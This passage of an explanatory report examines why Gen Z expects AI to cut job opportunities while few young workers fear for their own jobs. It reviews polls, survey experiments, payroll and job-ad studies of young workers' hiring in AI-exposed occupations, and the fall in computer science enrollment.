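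Young people's current jobs may also differ from the ones they want. A student who works in a café while training as an accountant may expect AI to reduce openings in accounting and still feel sure that the café will need staff. Quinnipiac's poll would count that student among both the 81% who expect fewer opportunities and the large majority of Gen Z workers who aren't concerned about their own job.

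The fall 2025 Harvard poll offers some support for this. It found that 59% of people aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, while 26% of Gen Z workers in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned about their present job. If the two polls were directly comparable, 33 of the 55 points in Gen Z's gap would lie between young people's prospects and their present jobs, and the other 22 between the job market in general and their own prospects. That split is rough, because the polls used different wording and Harvard also asked people without jobs.

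Quinnipiac's split by type of work can't test the idea well, because the categories are broad and don't separate a temporary job from the start of a career. Blue-collar workers were 10 points less concerned about their own jobs than white-collar workers. With that gap, if Gen Z had 20 more blue-collar and 20 fewer white-collar workers per hundred, the share of its workers who were concerned would be only 2 points lower.

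### Optimism about one's own risk

Triantoro's explanation in the March 2026 release was that people seemed readier to predict a tougher job market than "to picture themselves on the losing end". In the classic 1980 study of this tendency, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others and bad events less likely. The bad events included being fired from a job.

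Weinstein found more of this optimism when people thought they could control an event, and when they had a stereotype of the kind of person it happens to. Both could apply to job loss from AI. A nurse or an electrician may picture the typical victim as a programmer or a call-center worker, and someone who is learning to use AI may feel that the skill will protect them.

Optimism of this kind could explain part of the gap in every generation, but it doesn't explain well why Gen Z's is the widest. If it did, Gen Z workers should be unusually unconcerned about their own jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of them were not concerned at all, close to the 51% of Gen X workers and 50% of Baby Boomers. Gen Z's gap is 15 points wider than the gap for all adults, and 11 of those points come from its answers about the job market. Optimistic young people should also expect to find work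 themselves even if others can't, which is hard to reconcile with the 59% in Harvard's poll.

Workers may not be underestimating their risk from AI. Hartley and colleagues compared workers' fears with data on layoffs and job postings through 2025 and found no statistically significant effect of AI on either, which makes their average estimate of a 20% risk within two years look high. This counts against the idea that only 30% of workers are concerned because the rest haven't noticed the danger. It doesn't refute Weinstein, since people can overestimate their own risk and still think others face a greater one. The fears could also prove correct later.

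A universal bias should also produce the same gap in every country. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that workers in the United States and the United Kingdom viewed AI as worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and especially India had the opposite view. The comparison is loose because the personal and societal scores combine different questions. Still, the reversal suggests that national circumstances, such as public debate or job protection, also affect the gap.

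### Judging the country separately from oneself

Another explanation is that people use different information to judge the national job market and their own job prospects, rather than starting from a national forecast and making an exception for themselves. The political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet made this argument about the economy in general around 1980. In US election surveys, they found only a weak connection between people's judgments of the national economy and the state of their own finances.

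The same seems to be true of automation. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) reports an early 2019 survey of 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and just over a quarter were concerned about losing their own job to automation within five years. The two answers were barely correlated (below 0.1).

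The low correlation between people's fears for the country and for their own jobs is strong evidence that optimism isn't the whole explanation. If everyone judged the national risk and then subtracted a similar amount for themselves, the people most worried about the country would also be the most worried about their own jobs, and the correlation would be high. It may have been lowered somewhat because only the personal question had a five-year limit.

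Arntz and colleagues also found that people's concern for their own job depended much more on their work, such as how routine it was, and on whether they had been unemployed before. In the United States, views about total unemployment varied with political beliefs. Quinnipiac's crosstabs fit this pattern well. Democrats and Republicans differed widely on the job market but hardly at all on their own jobs, while the reverse was true of white-collar and blue-collar workers.

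People can judge the job market and their own jobs separately, which allows a wide gap between the two views among Gen Z but doesn't predict one. Looking for work is a plausible reason that young people are especially gloomy about the job market. *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Kuchler and Zafar in which people who became unemployed grew more pessimistic about unemployment nationwide. Young people who apply for jobs without success may generalize in the same way. If so, Gen Z adults who are looking for work should be more pessimistic about the job market than those in steady jobs, but Quinnipiac didn't publish that comparison.

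Gen Z's gap grew from 42 points in April 2025 to 55 in March 2026. With the sample sizes assumed earlier, the margin of error for that 13-point increase is roughly ±18 points, so the increase may be only sampling error.

### What happens when people read about AI and jobs

Survey experiments can show whether information changes these views. Researchers randomly assign what each person reads, so any difference in answers between groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the text.

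Expert forecasts seem to change people's expectations only slightly. In May and June 2024, Aoki and colleagues told some full-time workers aged 20 to 59 that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and others 47%. The analysis covered 2,399 people in the United States and 1,726 in Japan. Everyone estimated the share of jobs that AI would replace in society before and after reading the figure. Among Americans with the same initial belief, those who read 47% then gave ten-year estimates only about 2 points higher, on average, than those who read 14%. Nearly half (46%) didn't change their ten-year estimate.

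People's forecast for jobs in general may affect what they expect for their own. In an experiment reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, US graduates who raised their estimate of job replacement also came to expect weaker demand for their current jobs. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the experiment shifted people's estimates so little.

People don't necessarily worry more about AI taking jobs when they are told it will happen sooner. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave US adults forecasts that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), among the 2,440 participants, those who read a forecast became more concerned about technological unemployment, but an earlier date generally had no greater effect. UC Merced's *People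 Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that when each forecast was considered separately, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. The result could also be due to chance, since the three groups were fairly small and the differences between them were slight.

Political messages had clearer effects in the largest of these experiments. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictional politician. The survey then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and why. The table compares the answers of people who read a statement with those of people who did not.

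| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

The 12-point rise shows that a short text can bring job losses to mind, but not that it changed anyone's forecast, because Battiston and colleagues asked for forecasts before showing the statements. The pessimistic statement also promised policies to protect workers, which may explain some of the extra support for intervention.

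Reassurance can also work. Arntz and colleagues told some participants that new technology doesn't necessarily reduce employment, and described a study of 17 countries in which robots had not done so. This lowered concern about overall unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). If answers follow a bell curve, that would lower a 70% result to about 65%. The effect hadn't faded when Arntz and colleagues surveyed participants again. Aoki, Battiston, Menon and their colleagues measured only immediate reactions.

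In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly assigned some of 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom to use generative AI. This didn't increase their sense of being at risk, and it made them more positive about the technology. By contrast, Hartley and colleagues found that US workers who used AI for more hours a week were more afraid of losing their jobs to it. People in threatened jobs may use AI more, or the fear may take more than one session to develop.

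Several experiments found that information about automation didn't change people's policy views. Menon and Zhang's forecasts didn't increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that in three earlier studies by Zhang, making people more aware of automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) found that a story about automation didn't increase Americans' support for government intervention, partly because they didn't consider automation especially unfair to workers.

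In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told US workers the probability of job loss in their occupation. The information changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted, but not what they planned to do to protect themselves.

*Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) reports two experiments, one with 1,202 adults in the United Kingdom and one with 1,200 in the United States. People who read that AI replaces labor reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with the future of AI than those who read that it creates labor. The experiments had no neutral group, so the differences could come from the negative description, the positive one or both.

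These experiments provide little evidence about Gen Z. Battiston and colleagues report their main results for all ages combined, and Arntz and colleagues compared effects by country, education and earlier beliefs but not by age. Aoki and colleagues considered age, but they surveyed only full-time workers, which leaves out most students and people looking for a first job.

### Whether news coverage caused the rise

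Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) says alarming headlines and predictions of mass job losses are "clearly influencing the bad vibes". That is plausible, but no available study shows that news coverage caused the rise in pessimism between April 2025 and March 2026.

The rise was much larger than the effect of a single message in these experiments. On the same bell-curve assumption, the increase from 56% to 70% among all adults is a shift of about 0.37 standard deviations, roughly two and a half times the effect of the reassuring text in the study by Arntz and colleagues. Gen Z's increase from 61% to 81% is a shift of about 0.60 standard deviations, roughly four times that effect. A year of headlines could have a much larger effect than one short text, or people could stop reacting after the first few headlines.

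The effect of the news is also hard to separate from the effect of the events it covers. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Verizon among the companies that have cited AI as a reason for large layoffs since 2025. Someone who became more pessimistic after reading about those layoffs was influenced by the companies' actions and explanations as well as by the news. A graduate who reads such a story during an unsuccessful job search has two reasons to be gloomy, and a poll can't show which mattered more.

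In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. On the bell-curve scale, that shift is about three-quarters as large as the one in expectations of fewer jobs overall. It should have been much smaller if news mainly affected people's views of the country. In the Boston Fed survey, the share worried about losing their job to AI roughly doubled during 2025, from 5% to 10%. Coverage of layoffs could have made people worry about their own jobs too, but so could changes at their workplaces.

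News might affect young people more than others. Aoki and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Malmendier and Nagel in which younger people changed their inflation expectations more after a surprise, because recent events made up more of their experience. The same could apply to AI and jobs, but Quinnipiac didn't publish results by how much news people follow.

A better test would follow the same people for months, recording what they read about AI, whether they were looking for work and what they expected to happen to jobs. Researchers could also pay a random half of them to avoid news about AI for several weeks. If that group's forecasts became less pessimistic than the others', news coverage would be at least part of the cause of the pessimism.

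## What employment data show about AI and young workers

Employment data support part of what Gen Z expects. Since late 2022, US employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties into exposed occupations, where current AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. The data don't show that AI has reduced the total number of jobs, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

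### Unemployment and hiring in 2026

The US job market was weak in November 2026. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that employers cut 6,000 jobs overall; analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell slightly, to 4.0%, because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 1 million over the year. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives revised gains of 3,000 jobs for September and 144,000 for October, so employers added an average of only 47,000 a month from September through November.

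Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. Much of the work in both industries is physical, so these losses don't suggest AI was the cause. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

Young graduates are having a harder time than the 4.0% suggests. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), citing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that their unemployment rate in August 2026 was higher than the rate for all workers. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate NPR interviewed, had sent about 450 applications in just under a year and gotten 19 interviews but no offers.

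*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without a degree. The paper uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and covers people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. It compares summer 2026 with earlier summers because graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as a new class starts looking for work all at once. Comparing those months with March 2026, when Quinnipiac took its poll, would therefore be misleading.

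The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them raises recent graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in this broader measure either.

The survey could still have missed a modest increase in unemployment. If it reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 8% were unemployed, the margin of error for the change between two summers would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000), or about ±2.4 percentage points, even without a design effect. The unemployment rate also misses people who settle for other work, since a graduate who trained as a data analyst and now works in a warehouse counts as employed. Finding out whether openings have become scarce in the occupations AI affects most requires data by occupation and a way to identify those occupations.

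### How researchers rate exposure

The most widely used ratings come from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, some of whom worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They took the tasks in each occupation from O*NET, a US government database. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. In the version that most employment studies use, a task scores 1 if a language model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

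An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' scores. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, three score 0.5 and three score 0. Its exposure is (4 + 1.5) ÷ 10, or 0.55. Researchers then rank occupations by exposure and divide them into five groups. Software developers and receptionists score high, and construction workers score low.

A high score doesn't mean jobs will disappear. If AI halves the time needed to draft a contract and clients respond by ordering twice as many, a law firm needs as many lawyers as before. The ratings also describe what AI could do, not what people use it for.

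The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people actually use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET tasks and records whether the user handed over the task or worked on it with Claude. The index covers only Anthropic's users, who may not be typical, but researchers can use it to separate occupations where AI mostly replaces effort from those where it mostly assists.

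### The payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists first published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data through June 2026. The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. The sample includes only firms with records for every month since January 2021, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Payroll records show who is on staff each month without relying on memory or survey responses.

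Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped these employees by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI, then compared headcounts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with those in June 2026.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups of occupations | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
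| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell to 89% of its starting level. If it had also grown by 10%, it would have reached 110%, so it was 19% lower than it would have been (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This 19% gap is the study's main result. It is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs, and employment itself fell by 11%.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. If it widened steadily after that, it was about 18% when Quinnipiac asked Gen Z about job opportunities in March 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that will now track these trends monthly.

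The pattern applies to only part of Gen Z. Quinnipiac's Gen Z respondents were aged 18 to 29, but the gap was smaller and less certain among people aged 26 to 30. The figures for ages 18 to 21 look similar to those for 22 to 25, but they come from fewer people and vary more. Among workers aged 22 to 25, 43% were in less exposed occupations to begin with, and employment in those occupations grew.

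Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Anthropic's index of how people use Claude. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use, while assisting use made no clear difference. The link weakened with age and almost disappeared among workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a general downturn in office work would follow how people use Claude.

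Differences between states are also consistent with AI reducing young people's employment, though less convincingly. Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, and fell least in the states that use it least. But states with heavy Claude use probably also have large technology industries, which struggled after 2022 for other reasons.

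Declines were steeper for young women than for young men, partly because women of every age work in occupations more exposed to AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, women were much more concerned than men about their own jobs, although that result covers workers of all ages.

### The comparison within firms

Young people in exposed occupations might simply work for companies that were doing badly for other reasons. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared groups of workers inside the same firm. Their model has roughly this form:

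log(expected employment) = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + group-and-month effect

A "group" is one of the five exposure groups, and they estimated the model separately for each age band. The firm-and-group effect accounts for lasting differences in the size of groups within a firm, such as a bank always employing more analysts than janitors. The firm-and-month effect absorbs anything that changes the whole firm's staffing in a given month, such as a 10% cut to every group. The estimate therefore measures how employment in exposed occupations changed relative to other occupations at the same firm.

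The study's headline figure used to come from this comparison, which showed a 13% relative decline with data through July 2025. In the November 2025 version, with data through September, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the decline at 16%. The 2026 revision instead leads with a simpler measure, which gives 19%. Comparing the three figures directly overstates how fast the gap has grown, because 2 of the 6 points between 13% and 19% come from the change of measure.

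The within-firm result has also become weaker. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that these estimates still point the same way but are now more sensitive to technical choices. The within-firm comparison was their strongest reply to the idea that young people in AI-exposed jobs just happened to work for struggling companies.

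### Junior staff at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) start from the firms that use AI. Their paper, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, uses LinkedIn résumés and job ads covering about 66 million workers at 281,000 US firms. They revised it in May 2026, but its data end in early 2025.

Firms don't usually announce that they have adopted AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for companies that were hiring people to install it. They searched 199 million job ads for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found about 603,000 matches. They then used a language model to pick out the 132,000 ads for jobs building generative AI into the firm's work. Any firm with at least one such ad counted as an adopter. That gave 10,433 firms, which made up under 4% of the total but had 16% of the jobs.

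They then compared the change in junior employment at adopters with the change at other firms, a method called difference-in-differences. If junior employment grew by 1% at adopters and 10% at other firms, the estimated effect would be −9 percentage points. The method relies on both groups following parallel trends before AI arrived, and junior employment did so from 2015 to 2022. The trends began to diverge in early 2023, and after six quarters junior employment was about 9% lower at adopters. Senior employment did not diverge in this way.

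A stricter version also compared junior with senior staff inside each firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company. The result was again about 9%. When Hosseini and Lichtinger measured time from each firm's first AI job ad instead of by calendar date, junior employment started falling about two quarters after the ad and was down 8% after eight quarters.

They also found that, at companies that adopted AI, tasks AI could do became rarer in ads for junior positions but not in ads for senior ones. This supports the idea that AI took over some of the work, although the estimates are only borderline statistically significant.

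"Junior" in this study refers to the level of the position, not age, so a 45-year-old who changed careers could count. Adopters also differ from other firms. They averaged about 546 employees, compared with 108, and about half were in information or professional services. Some companies use AI but never advertise for someone to install it, so the study counts them in the comparison group. If AI reduced their junior hiring too, the true effect is larger than 9%.

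### Interest rates, the pandemic and tax rules

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, are among those who have suggested the rate increases as another possible explanation for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adjusting their estimates to account for how strongly each occupation's employment had responded to past rate changes. The table shows the results of this and several other adjustments. Each figure is the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed of the five groups, for workers aged 22 to 25.

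| Adjusted for | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | ±8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17 points | ±8 |
| Share of job ads that offer remote work | −15 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points | ±10 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | −8 points | ±11 |

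Adjusting for interest rates made no difference to the result. Construction, which is very sensitive to rates, has low exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed occupations more. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries, and software companies may have reacted differently in 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same objection by checking how firms responded to unexpected Federal Reserve decisions, and found no sign that junior employment was more sensitive to them at AI adopters. The gap has also kept widening well after rates peaked.

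Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the decline. Exposed occupations did well in 2020, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. Among workers in their early twenties, employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level and has since fallen about 30 points from its peak. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by about November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. A correction should have stopped at that point, so over-hiring alone is a poor explanation for the years since. Still, the earlier swings show that relative employment in these occupations can change by more than 10 points without AI. The title of a 2026 paper by Frank and colleagues, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, makes a similar objection.

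A US tax change that took effect in 2022 also made programmers more expensive to employ, because companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. But the gap was much the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, and when they left out technology companies. Congress restored the full deduction for research done in the United States in July 2025, and the gap has widened since.

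### Education and remote work

Education is the most serious rival explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the difference shrank from 18 points to 9, and the margin of error then included zero. Something other than AI could have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or education could be part of how AI affects employment, because language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

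The data can't establish which explanation is right, but one result favors AI. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, such as many clerical jobs, employment of young people also fell in those more exposed to AI and grew in those less exposed. Problems specific to graduates can't easily explain that pattern.

Studies conflict on whether remote work explains the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person, and many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Using online résumés and job ads, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as payroll data allowed and still found a link with AI. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allowed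 remote work. The two explanations may overlap, since companies that moved work online may find it easier to hand some of it to AI.

### Whether the decline came too early

The gap began to open in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and often made mistakes. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argued that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting. If he is right, AI can't have replaced many junior staff in 2023.

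Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies may have acted on what they expected AI to do. A firm that thinks AI will soon do junior work has a reason not to hire beginners now, since it would have to train them and might later have to let them go. This would explain why the decline started early and why firms cut hiring instead of dismissing people. The researchers can't test this explanation directly with their data. If it is right and companies have overestimated AI, some of the lost hiring could come back.

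The gap has so far not widened faster as AI has improved. It grew by about 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025, or 0.47 points a month, and by about 4 points in the next 11 months, or 0.36 a month. Because these figures are rounded, the safest conclusion is that the pace has stayed about the same. This fits employers adjusting steadily better than it fits each new model immediately replacing more people, but it also fits a slow trend that has little to do with AI.

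### Why other data show less

The payroll study's result is much larger than the result in official survey data. In the ADP sample, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones from 2022 to 2024. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a difference of 2 points, with a margin of error of about ±3.

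The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the difference was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most on education, health care and public administration, where the payroll data show a small decline in exposed occupations relative to others and the survey shows a large increase. Part of this discrepancy may come from the survey's weights, which the Census Bureau revised to improve its estimates of immigration. Without weights, the overall difference in the survey is about 5 points. ADP's sample also leans toward large firms and exposed occupations. If small companies outside the sample hired some of the young people whom large ones turned away, the payroll data would exaggerate the loss. So the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

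The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how far the mix of occupations across the entire labor market has changed since ChatGPT's release. It reasons that if AI were replacing people on a large scale, exposed occupations would make up a shrinking share of all jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix was broadly stable over the first 33 months. In a later report quoted by Fortune (2026) in February, the Budget Lab still found "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level".

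This doesn't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in exposed occupations in November 2022. A 19% shortfall in a group of that size is about 1% of all jobs. A measure of the whole labor market could easily miss it, even though it would matter a great deal to people looking for their first job.

The Danish economists Humlum and Vestergaard reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than a percent or two. This is strong evidence that by 2024 AI had little effect on people who were already working in Denmark,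 but weaker evidence about first jobs, because people who haven't been hired have no pay or hours to measure.

Comparisons of AI users with non-users in Denmark and the United States can misstate AI's effect on employment. Companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to change their staffing anyway. Companies that haven't adopted AI may also be hiring less because they expect to adopt it, which would make the comparison understate AI's effect.

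Anthropic, which has a stake in the question as an AI company, has published its own analysis. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), its economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that hiring of young workers in those occupations had slowed. Their results fit both the payroll study and the studies that find little overall effect.

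Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is a fair judgment about what AI has caused, but it is too cautious about the decline itself, which researchers have now found in several unrelated datasets.

### Fewer openings in exposed occupations

Good evidence supports the claim that young people face fewer entry-level openings in exposed occupations. In the payroll data, the difference between more and less exposed young workers comes from hiring and emerged after 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the same at firms that adopted AI. Those firms also posted fewer ads for junior positions, so a shortage of applicants is unlikely to be the cause. Westby, Modestino and Cheng studied online job ads for software developers in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level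 Software Work* (2026), and Fairlie and Wu list them among the researchers who have found sizable declines.

Using government records, Tucker's 2026 working paper for the Census Bureau also found that fewer young people were entering jobs in the industries more exposed to AI, and that interest rates explained little of the decline. These records cover far more employers than ADP's sample does. But according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), they arrive four to six months late and list a worker's industry but not their occupation. Tucker could therefore tell if fewer young people were joining banks, for example, but not whether the drop was among analysts or security guards.

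AI has probably caused some of this decline, though nobody has shown how much. Hiring has slowed for workers of all ages and across occupations since 2022, which hurts people without a job more than people who have one. A young applicant in 2026 therefore faces a general slowdown plus an extra decline in occupations exposed to AI, and only the extra decline could be evidence about AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and young people's starting salaries.

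### Fewer jobs overall

Employment in the ADP sample grew by 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI it grew by 4%, so the data don't support the claim that AI has already reduced the total number of jobs. Some of that growth appears because the sample leaves out firms that closed, but this should affect exposed and less exposed occupations alike.

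Hosseini and Lichtinger's result is also small as a share of all jobs. Firms that adopted AI have 16% of the jobs in the data, and about 41% of their staff are junior. If junior employment at these firms is 9% lower, that is about 0.6% of all jobs (0.16 × 0.41 × 0.09). The national effect could be larger or smaller, because a comparison between two sets of firms can't detect a change that affects both, such as new jobs at companies that supply AI or lower demand everywhere.

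These data don't prove the 81% of Gen Z wrong, because Quinnipiac asked about the future. Respondents who took "job opportunities" to mean openings for office work were describing a change that can already be measured, while those who meant the total number of jobs were predicting one that hasn't happened yet.

### Loss of existing jobs

The claim that AI is displacing many people from their current jobs has the least support. In the payroll data, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was no smaller in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with little exposure. Junior staff at firms that adopted AI also became less likely to leave than those at other firms. If companies were replacing them with AI, departures should have gone up. Workers may be staying because they can't find better jobs, which could hide a small rise in dismissals.

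This agrees with the layoff data from Hartley and colleagues and from Gallup, and it fits Gen Z workers' low concern about their own jobs.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, in which Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), working with the state's employment department, follow claims for unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the tracker provides suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. California has an unusual number of technology companies, so the same may not be true elsewhere. People generally need a recent work history to claim unemployment insurance, so the tracker can pick up lost jobs but not graduates who never found a first one.

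## Whether young people change their studies and careers

Some students have changed their field of study because of AI, but far more expect it to reduce job opportunities. In an October 2025 survey, 47% of US college students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their field because of AI, and 16% said they had changed it. Enrollment records show a large drop in one field, computer science, which has lost about a fifth of its undergraduates at four-year colleges in two years.

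### Thinking about a change and making one

Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports the survey, which Gallup ran with the Lumina Foundation, a charity that works on education after high school. The survey covered 2,368 students working toward a bachelor's degree and 1,433 working toward an associate degree, which usually takes two years. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI has students rethinking their majors*, report that it asked students how much they had thought about changing their major or field "because of the impact AI might have". Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) adds the results for all students and the first column's results for men and women.

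| Students | Thought about changing at least a fair amount | Had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 42% | 13% |
| Associate degree | 56% | 19% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| All | 47% | 16% |

In every group, the share who had changed was about a third of the share who had thought about it.

Students in vocational fields were the most likely to have considered a change, at 71%, compared with 70% in technology, 54% in business and 52% in engineering. The vocational figure is surprising if young people see hands-on work as safe from AI, although "vocational" may include office and IT courses.

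A student who left programming because AI can write code counts toward the 16%, but so does one who switched into machine learning because it looked promising, which means the figure doesn't measure fear. The students were aged 18 to 59, so not all were Gen Z, and they came from an opt-in online panel, not a random sample.

The figure also looks high next to enrollment records. The United States has about 15.5 million undergraduates, so 16% would be about 2.5 million. Computer science, the field with the largest drop, lost about 53,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges that fall. Many changes could cancel out, as when one student leaves marketing for accounting and another does the opposite. But some students probably gave AI as the reason for a change they would have made anyway.

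### The fall in computer science

The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, collects enrollment records from nearly all US colleges. The table shows its results for computer and information sciences, a category that also includes subjects such as information technology. The fall 2026 figures come from its Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), and the spring figures come from the center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). A dash means no figure is given.

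| Change from a year earlier | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 | Fall 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, four-year colleges | −8.1% | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Computer science, two-year colleges | – | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Computer science, graduate | −14.0% | – | −10.4% |
| All fields and levels | +1.0% | +1.0% | +0.2% |

According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026), four-year colleges had about 606,000 computer science undergraduates in fall 2025. That was down from about 659,000 in fall 2024, and a further fall of 12.4% would leave about 531,000.

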